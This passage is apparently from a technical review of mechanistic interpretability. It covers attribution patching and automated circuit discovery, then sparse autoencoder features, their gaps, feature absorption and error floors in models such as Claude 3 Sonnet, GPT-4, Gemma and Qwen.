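*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ACDC rediscovered the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for the year-completion task without human guidance. But ACDC needs a run for each connection it tests, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads.

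Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. Let a be a part's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and m the score. The estimate is:

estimated change in m = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a measures how quickly the score changes when the activation changes slightly. The formula is a first-order, or linear, approximation because it assumes this rate stays constant from a to a′.

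The figures below show the compute needed for one pair of prompts on a model with 40 layers of 25 heads, or 1,000 heads in total. The connection count includes only connections from one head to another in a later layer.

| Method | What it measures | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1,000 heads | 1,002 forward |
| ACDC | Up to 487,500 connections | Up to 487,500 forward, plus the initial runs |
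| Attribution patching | All the heads or all the connections | 2 forward and 1 backward |

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the approximation to connections. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates matched the true patching effects poorly (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice the true size. Yet on two of three tasks, the method was better than ACDC at recovering circuits found by hand. This is possible because, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, finding a circuit depends more on ranking the connections correctly than on measuring each effect accurately. Syed and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect benchmark.

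### Where the approximation fails

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching can miss an important part of a model. One occurs when an attention head already puts almost all its attention on one token. Suppose the head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first receives 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a matching score. At s = 6 the attention is 0.998, and small changes in s barely affect it. If patching lowers s to −2, the attention falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Attribution patching extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at s = 6, so it estimates a drop of only 0.02.

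The other failure occurs when a part affects the answer through two routes whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect, through later parts, is −9, for a total of +1. If the approximation overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −9.9, the estimated total is only +0.1 and the part looks unimportant.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the first problem by recalculating the attention exactly and approximating only what follows. They addressed the second by running an extra backward pass for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked. They recommended drawing up a shortlist from the estimates and checking it with real patching. This check removes false alarms but can't recover a part that never reached the shortlist, so they also patched random groups of the remaining parts to estimate what the method might have missed.

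More recently, Zhang and Wang (2026) found evidence in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the error depends mostly on how later layers respond to a change, and hardly at all on how nonlinear the patched component is. They added the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the gradient changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. A standard alternative, which averages gradients along the path between the two activations, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

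### How large the newer methods have gone

Circuit searches that need less compute than ACDC have been run on larger models, but most tests still use models far smaller than frontier models. Edge pruning uses gradient descent on all the connections at once to learn which to keep. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that it has been used on CodeLlama-13B, a model 100 times larger than those that automated methods usually handle. CodeLlama-13B still has less than 1/200 of Kimi K3's total parameters.

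The 2026 studies mostly use smaller models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and accepted only circuits with at least 85% faithfulness. Zhang and Wang's largest model had 9 billion parameters.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), by Yin, Wei and colleagues, also covers models of up to 9 billion parameters. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations and uses regression to find which parts of a model predict which others, without intervening on the model. On 16 artificial networks with known circuits, and on the indirect-object task, it recovered the structure about as accurately as leading methods, with much less computation. But one part can predict another's activation without causing it, and Yin and colleagues say their method lacks the faithfulness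 guarantees of methods that optimise for faithfulness directly.

The largest model in this group is Llama-70B, which Uddin, Alam and Pasha study in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026). They report that circuits preserved up to 91% of behaviour on modular arithmetic. The circuits consist of learned features and leave out attention heads, so they aren't evidence of whether circuits made of heads recur. Uddin and colleagues also concede that their validation is circular, because it relies on the same kind of ablation as the search. This makes the result weak evidence that faithful circuit discovery works at 70 billion parameters.

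Methods that use little compute can produce unfaithful circuits even in small models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find indirect-object circuits in GPT-2, keeping 5% of the connections. When the researchers tested each circuit on the type of sentence they had used to find it, faithfulness ranged from −0.85 to 0.40, far below the score Wang and colleagues reported for the circuit they assembled by hand.

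### Architecture and size

Some large models might be easier to analyse than small ones because of their architecture. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models with three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, whereas Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. Many current models use something similar, so a difference in how easily the two families can be analysed would matter for frontier models.

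Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage on each task:

| Model | Indirect object | Repeating a pattern | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

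The smallest Pythia model could not do the pattern task. The last column uses facts that every model in a family knew.

On these counts, the type of model matters far more than its size. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in a few heads, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The factual questions also used a different format for each family.

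The ablation counts may not measure the same thing either. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads. If each of the six ablations on the pattern task removed a different set, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36 heads, more than the 22 that Pythia-1.4B lost. Sharing could not explain the whole gap in factual recall, but those figures are unstable. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts that model itself knew, the count fell from 93 to 4. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text reports eight ablations, but its table lists one.

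A more serious problem is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer, whose output every later layer can read. Disabling it might disrupt the model's processing of text in general, in which case the resulting errors wouldn't show where the model handles names or facts. Venkatesh's control experiments, which disabled heads or layers elsewhere, show that the first layer is unusually important, but not that it contains a circuit for either task. Measuring how well the models predict ordinary text with that head disabled would help distinguish general disruption from damage to a specific circuit. To separate the effect of attention design from that of training, researchers would need models that differ only in whether their heads share keys and values.

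## Do sparse autoencoders still find meaningful features in production models?

Circuit searches start from parts a model already has, such as attention heads. Sparse autoencoders instead learn a dictionary of directions in the model's activations. If a model stores its features in superposition, each neuron contributes to many of them, so these directions should be easier to interpret than the neurons. Anthropic researchers showed in 2023 that this works in a one-layer model. In production models, the method still finds features that people can recognise and use to change the model's behaviour. But it misses many others, and the features it finds depend partly on how researchers train the autoencoder.

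### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of feature directions v. Its encoder computes one weight f per feature by multiplying x by a matrix, adding a constant to each result and replacing negative values with 0. Together, these weights are called the sparse code. The decoder then adds up the weighted directions and a constant to get the reconstruction x̂.

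Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖vᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying by the length of v prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by making f tiny and v very long. Training doesn't specify which concepts to look for, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

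The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature of length 1 should have strength 10. The autoencoder minimises (10 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 10 − λ/2, so with λ = 2 the strength comes out as 9. Two later variants avoid this. TopK keeps the k largest values in the code, sets the rest to 0 and needs no penalty on their size. JumpReLU sets a value to 0 if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

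### The one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. The neurons were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and looked most closely at an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

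One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active, so weak activations are a much less reliable sign of Arabic script. When the researchers held the feature at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed to match the feature's meaning. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature's direction, because the autoencoder was trained only on activations, without information about their effects on the output.

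To find out whether typical features are as clear, one of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He used examples from the whole range of activation strengths, since a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning in its strongest examples. The median feature scored 12, where scores above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not think of any explanation for it.

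The group also automated the rating. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new text. In a second test, Claude used the explanation to predict which next tokens the feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Automatic scores became the usual way to judge dictionaries too large for people to read.

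### Claude 3 Sonnet

Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

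The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at 10 times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

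Other features are more abstract. One responds to mistakes in code, including a misspelt variable, a division by zero and an invalid input. It fires on the misspelling "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme programs but not in an English sentence. Turning it up made Sonnet invent an error message for correct code, while turning it down made Sonnet give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

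Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so we can't infer from them what most of the dictionary contains. The steering experiments also push features far beyond their usual range. An ablation experiment is closer to normal operation because it removes features only where they are already active. The researchers gave Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and removed the active features one at a time. The two that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were features for wanting to be alone and for sadness.

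To assess typical features, the researchers compared 100 random features from the smallest dictionary with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, explained the features significantly better than the neurons. Most features also had no close match among individual neurons. In a random sample, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. The advantage of features over neurons, which Bricken and colleagues had measured in a one-layer model, therefore also appeared in a production model.

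Templeton and colleagues found it harder to test whether a feature responds to everything it should. They could collect the texts that activate a feature and check those texts against its description. But finding texts that fit the description and fail to activate the feature requires an unbiased sample of everything related to the concept, and they had no rigorous way to get one.

### Rare concepts and dead features

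Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. They investigated such gaps using 100 to 200 single-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a name had its own feature depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training data.

The cutoff also depended on how many features were alive. Some features stop responding to anything during training, and researchers call them dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive on 10 million tokens. A name had an even chance of its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features:

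| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive | Even chance for a name that occurs slightly less than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

Making the dictionary eight times larger, from 4.2 to 33.6 million features, therefore gave only about four times as many live features. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the layer they studied contains.

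A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. If it has no feature for New York City, for example, the features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could still identify the city when active together. But a researcher looking for a New York City feature would not find one, and such gaps matter most for rare and dangerous subjects.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI largely solved the problem of dead features. In their experiments, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They started each feature with the same direction in the encoder as in the decoder, and they added a term to the loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their GPT-4 autoencoder were dead. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the Sonnet dictionary that was twice as large.

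Although more features were live, Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of the random activations they inspected, especially in GPT-4, were "not yet adequately monosemantic", meaning they did not fit a single concept. They thought better techniques and larger dictionaries might fix this.

Gao and colleagues also identified a weakness in automatic scoring. One feature they discuss responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "responds to stop" gets a high score because it predicts every case in which the feature fires. It also predicts that the feature will fire on every other use of "stop", so if 10 of every 100 uses follow "don't" or "can't", the explanation is wrong for the other 90. They expected this error to become more serious as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries contain narrower features.

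### Open collections

Outside researchers can't examine Sonnet or GPT-4 in this way, but several groups have published autoencoders for open models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides JumpReLU autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models. Two of these, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixtures of experts, so the method also runs on that design.

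These collections cover many more layers than the studies of Sonnet and GPT-4, but their dictionaries are much smaller. The widest in *Qwen-Scope* has about 128,000 features, while the largest Sonnet dictionary has more than 250 times as many. If the rule from Sonnet also applies to Qwen, the widest *Qwen-Scope* dictionary would have separate features only for concepts that occur more than about once in 130,000 tokens, so it would suit research on common concepts but miss most rare ones.

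### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary adds rare concepts and also divides common ones. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and traced it for base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols.

With 512 features, the dictionary for the one-layer model had a single base64 feature, which seemed to respond to all base64 strings. With 4,096 features, it had three. One responded more strongly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found that they encoded ordinary text.

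The separate feature for digits reflects how the tokenizer divides text. The tokenizer usually joins adjacent digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not another digit. The digit feature therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token. The split captured a real distinction in the model's predictions that the researchers had not thought to look for.

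Feature splitting continues in production models. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Sonnet dictionary became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so the number of San Francisco features found in Sonnet depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues were optimistic about splitting because a small dictionary might summarize a large one. However, features in their dictionaries sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the small and large versions did not form a simple tree.

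### Feature absorption

When a feature splits, the narrower features usually still cover what the broad one did. Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains in the dictionary but fails to activate on some of the inputs it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 using features for a word's first letter. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a more specific feature for that word activated instead.

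The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation on "short" is their sum. Two dictionaries can both reconstruct every word perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "snake" | "Starts with S" | "Starts with S" |
| Active on "short" | "Starts with S" and "short" | "Short" only |
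| Direction of the "short" feature | "Is the word short" | The sum of both directions |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" (λ = 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2, or about 1.41 |

Training favours the second dictionary because it has the same reconstruction error and a lower sparsity penalty. Training a TopK autoencoder also favours absorption, because it frees one of the k active latents for another feature.

Someone who reads the texts that activate the S feature will see only words that start with S and will conclude that the feature works perfectly. The same could happen with a deception feature that doesn't activate on one kind of deception. Testing for gaps requires a list of cases that should activate the feature, which is easy to write for first letters but not for most of the concepts that matter for safety.

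Common measures of quality can improve while absorption gets worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for autoencoders with about 64,000 features on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. With 100 times as much training data, loss recovered rose from 98.4% to 98.9% and the automatic interpretability score rose from 0.85 to 0.87, but measured absorption also rose, from 2.6% to 12%.

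### Whether different dictionaries agree

If sparse autoencoders find the units a model uses, two autoencoders should find the same ones. Bricken and colleagues tested a version of this by training a second one-layer model from a different random starting point and training a separate autoencoder on it. They paired each feature from the first autoencoder with the feature from the second that responded most similarly. The median correlation between paired features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91.

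A median of 0.72 means many features had only a rough counterpart. The two dictionaries may have split concepts in different places, or the two models may have learned different features. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both the models and the dictionaries differed.

In 2025, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model and concluded that autoencoders do not find a canonical set of units. They moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these features could replace ones the smaller dictionary already had, but others added information it lacked, which implies that small dictionaries are incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it broke many of them down further. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into components for "scientist", "Germany"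 and "famous person". This implies that the features of large dictionaries aren't basic units.

Templeton and colleagues saw the first effect in Sonnet too. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco ones, and the smallest had no comparable features there.

The best dictionary size also depends on the model, and GPT-2 small is a poor guide. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, how much the model's loss rose on questions about that author divided by how much it rose on questions about others. They also measured overlap, the number of features active on both groups of questions divided by the number active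 on at least one.

| Model | Selectivity, 4,000 features | Selectivity, 64,000 features | Overlap, 4,000 features | Overlap, 64,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.6 | 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.1 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Larger dictionaries did not help with this task in GPT-2 small, but in the three larger models they separated one author from the others better and made the suppression more precise. Testing only GPT-2 small would have missed this benefit. All four models are tiny by current standards, and the study used one artificial dataset.

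More features can also make a dictionary less reliable in some parts of a model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features on Qwen3-1.7B. For attention outputs, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently at the same sparsity. They suggest splitting and absorption as causes but did not test this.

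### Dictionaries with a hierarchy

Standard sparse autoencoder training treats every feature alike, although concepts form hierarchies. For example, the word "short" belongs to the broader category of words that start with S. Two newer designs build a hierarchy into the dictionary of features.

A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of features and then with progressively larger groups. The small group has no room for a feature as narrow as "short", so its "starts with S" feature has to respond to "short" as well, or the first reconstruction will be less accurate. The Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders are trained this way. Google DeepMind says on its Gemma Scope page that this helps them detect more useful concepts, but gives no figures.

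*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assigns each narrow feature to a broader parent, allowing it to be active only when the parent is. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", then "short" can't turn off "starts with S" without turning itself off too. During training, the method periodically moves dead features to parents whose reconstructions are poor.

Two features can pass the test that the parent is active whenever the child is, yet make no sense as a pair. Cao and colleagues found a feature with no evident meaning that fired on 20% of tokens, so it qualified as the parent of almost any other feature. Another feature responded to expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature that responded to those words counted as its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions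 of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept.

In one comparison, tree-structured autoencoders matched or outperformed TopK and Matryoshka versions on absorption and splitting, and they produced fewer false parent-child pairs. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers defects that researchers already know how to measure. A better score on first-letter features is only indirect evidence about whether a deception feature has gaps.

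### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

An autoencoder might find patterns that come from the text itself, even if the model has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers in each of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed what the model had learned, and training a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the new features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" or a full stop, which is unsurprising because even a scrambled network receives a different vector for each token. Other features responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible explanations for them. The researchers concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

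They reached that conclusion by reading the features, and an automatic score might not have supported it. If a feature responds to the word "span", that description explains it very well, so the feature would score highly even though it comes from an untrained network. In 2025, Heap and colleagues compared trained transformers with randomly initialised ones and found that the two had similar automatic interpretability scores.

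In 2026 Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. In some of their baselines, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. These autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on automatic interpretability scores and on tests of how well features detect concepts and edit the model's behaviour.

A high average score therefore shows that short descriptions fit the texts that activate an autoencoder's features, but it can't establish that these are the model's own features. Scoring higher than neurons can't establish this either, because random features might also beat neurons.

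Bricken and colleagues argue that a feature's effects on the output must come from the model, since the autoencoder has no access to them. Korznikov and colleagues' results weaken this argument as a defence of whole dictionaries, because their random baselines also did well on editing. Agreement between dictionaries for separately trained models is not strong evidence that the features come from the models either, because those models learned from the same text, and patterns in the text could explain why their features match.

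Abstract features are better evidence. The Korean and English sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge share almost no tokens, and a picture of the bridge shares none with either. There is no reason for a network with random weights to represent all three similarly, so this feature must reflect something Sonnet learned. The code-error feature, which did not activate on the same misspelling in English prose, is also hard to explain by tokens alone. It would be more informative to count how many features in a dictionary pass tests like these, in a trained model and in a scrambled copy of it, than to report an average score, which counts a feature for the word "span" as much as one for the bridge.

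## How much of a large model do sparse autoencoders leave unexplained?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may miss much of what a model represents, even if every feature in it reflects something the model learned. The resulting error is substantial in production models and falls slowly as dictionaries grow.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues report that each of their three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations at the one layer they studied, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

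To estimate how much GPT-4 needs the part that its autoencoder misses, Gao and colleagues converted the damage to its predictions into training compute, which is how they arrived at their figure of 10%. The conversion works like this:

1. Run GPT-4 on test text with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the residual stream at one layer, and measure the loss.
2. Find how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss.
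3. Divide that amount by GPT-4's own pretraining compute.

The second step is possible because loss falls predictably as compute increases. Loss also falls slowly, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. For example, if the part of the loss that further training can remove is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is compute, then a 12% rise in that part is equivalent to training with a tenth of the compute, since 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

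The 10% figure therefore isn't the share of GPT-4's features that the autoencoder found. It still shows a serious limitation for research on frontier models, because the abilities that set them apart from models trained with less compute may depend on what the reconstruction leaves out. The test also replaced activations at only one layer, and replacing them at several layers at once would probably degrade performance more.

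### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that relates the error to the size of the dictionary, to their GPT-4 autoencoders. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write it in this form:

L(n, k) = A(k) / n^r(k) + B(k)

Here L is the fraction of variance unexplained, n is the number of features in the dictionary and k is the number active on each token. With natural logarithms, the fitted values are:

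- A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
- r(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
- B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term of L shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, B, is an irreducible error, or floor, that depends only on k. At k = 50 the law becomes L = 1.68/n^0.181 + 0.19, which gives:

| Features in the dictionary | Error that shrinks | Floor | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 20% | 19% | 39% |
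| 1 million | 14% | 19% | 33% |
| 17 million | 8% | 19% | 27% |

Halving the part of the unexplained share that shrinks as features are added takes 2^(1/0.181), or about 46, times as many features. A dictionary of 17 million features would have to grow to about 770 million, and the total unexplained share would fall only from 27% to 23%. Gao and colleagues also found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so the larger dictionary would need about 12 times as many tokens and 550 times as much computation. Halving the total is impossible under this law, because 14% is below the floor.

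Allowing more active features helps only a little. Raising their number, k, from 50 to 100 lowers the floor to 18% and the total for 17 million features to 24%. The law holds only when k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

The floor is a constant in a fitted curve, so it applies to dictionaries of roughly the sizes people have trained and isn't an absolute limit. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a floor, but including one made their fits substantially better. One explanation they considered is that activations contain some unstructured noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders on random numbers with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's residual stream. Error fell with the number of features at an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small's real activations. Halving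 the error would take 14 times as many features at an exponent of 0.26 and 33 million times as many at 0.04.

The law also changes with model size. The larger models in Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 series needed larger dictionaries and had worse exponents, so each further reduction in error required a larger increase in the number of features. If the exponent fell from 0.20 to 0.15, for example, halving the error would take about 100 times as many features instead of 32. Gao and colleagues kept k at 32 for all the models in this comparison. If larger models represent more properties of each token at once, some of the extra error comes from that limit.

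### Linear and nonlinear error

Researchers sometimes call the unexplained variance dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it consists of features that a larger dictionary would find. They used published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and divided the error into two parts:

1. Compute the error e = x − x̂ for about 247,000 activations.
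2. On 150,000 of them, fit the linear map M that best predicts e from x.
3. On the rest, call Mx the linear error and e − Mx the nonlinear error.

Features missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should appear mainly in the linear part of its error, which is the part a linear map can predict from the activation. For example, if the dictionary lacks one feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others, the error is the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute exactly.

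The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. When Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes with about the same number of active features, the larger ones had less linear error. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance, so larger autoencoders would not reduce it if the trend continues. At other layers it seemed to fall somewhat, but there were too few autoencoder sizes to be sure.

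Further tests suggested that linear and nonlinear error differ in substance. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each. The autoencoder trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable on an automatic test. These differences are modest, so nonlinear error may still contain some undiscovered features.

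The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the damage to those predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear part were noise that had no effect on later layers, adding it back would have made little difference.

Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. A better algorithm for choosing the active features and their strengths lowered the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions of earlier parts of the model predicted only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. Larger dictionaries did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that some activations are hard for any dictionary of this kind to reconstruct.

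### Curved features

Some of the difficulty may come from features that aren't single directions. For example, a model might represent the months of the year as points on a circle, which is a simple manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent).

An autoencoder can reconstruct a circle with four features, one for each direction along two axes. Using dozens of features that each respond to a short arc can lower the training loss slightly further. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how this would affect large dictionaries by treating training as a choice of how many dictionary features to assign to each of the model's features, with the model's more common features counting for more.

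Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+a), and the error on a feature covered by m dictionary features is proportional to 1/m^b. If b is greater than a, the number of model features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If b is less than a, the number grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many model features. In one simulation with a single very common manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million of the model's features.

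Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether autoencoders trained on real models use large numbers of features to cover manifolds, but most of their evidence points against it. In their tests on artificial manifolds, autoencoders used thousands of features only when every point had the same strength. When strength varied, as it does for features in real models, they used only about two features per dimension. Dictionaries that covered manifolds finely should also contain many nearly parallel directions, but the researchers found few of these in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In the one dictionary they examined closely, the nearly identical neighbours were dead features.

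Zaher and colleagues instead attribute the floor to curvature. A few active features can match a curved surface only near one point, as a tangent plane does. The error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point. A circle causes no lasting error, because two active features can span the plane it lies in. But a surface with 15 dimensions can bend in up to 15 × 16/2, or 120, further directions, so matching it fully could take 135 active features, more than the 50 in the example above.

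The researchers tested this idea by comparing the shape of the activations at all 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B with the errors of 844 published autoencoders. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how quickly the error fell with dictionary size. Each of their measures of shape also predicted results for held-out blocks of layers better than any formula based on depth. This suggests that curvature, which changes with depth, was not just a stand-in for a layer's position in the model.

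They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds, where they could vary curvature and the number of dimensions separately. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell. Curvature best predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, which was almost zero for flat manifolds.

The evidence from real models is weaker. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six Gemma layers. Layers with more curvature had higher floors, but they also had more dimensions, so the higher floors may not be due to curvature. Some of the published autoencoders were also undertrained for their size, and the largest were probably furthest from convergence. This undertraining could account for part of the apparent floor and part of the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found.

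A high floor can also be mistaken for slow improvement. At three layers of Gemma 2 2B, formulas without a floor gave exponents that fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Formulas with a floor gave exponents between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers. So two models can appear to improve at different rates when the difference is in their floors.

### Massive activations

All these results depend on the measure of error, and the usual measure can be misleading. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values at particular tokens, often the first in a text. Delisle and Tan show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

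Autoencoders reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If w is its share of the variance, the error on everything else is therefore approximately:

error outside the direction ≈ total error / (1 − w)

In Qwen2.5-7B, a single direction accounts for 99.888% of the variance (w), which leaves 0.112% outside it. The autoencoder's total error is 0.037% of the variance, so the error outside the direction is 0.037/0.112, or 33%. The autoencoder therefore explains 99.96% of the variance but misses a third of what Delisle and Tan call the content.

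The autoencoders were trained on one layer of each of nine models. Each autoencoder had four features per dimension of the residual stream, with up to 64 active on each token. The last column shows how much the model's loss rose, in nats, when the reconstructions replaced the layer's original activations.

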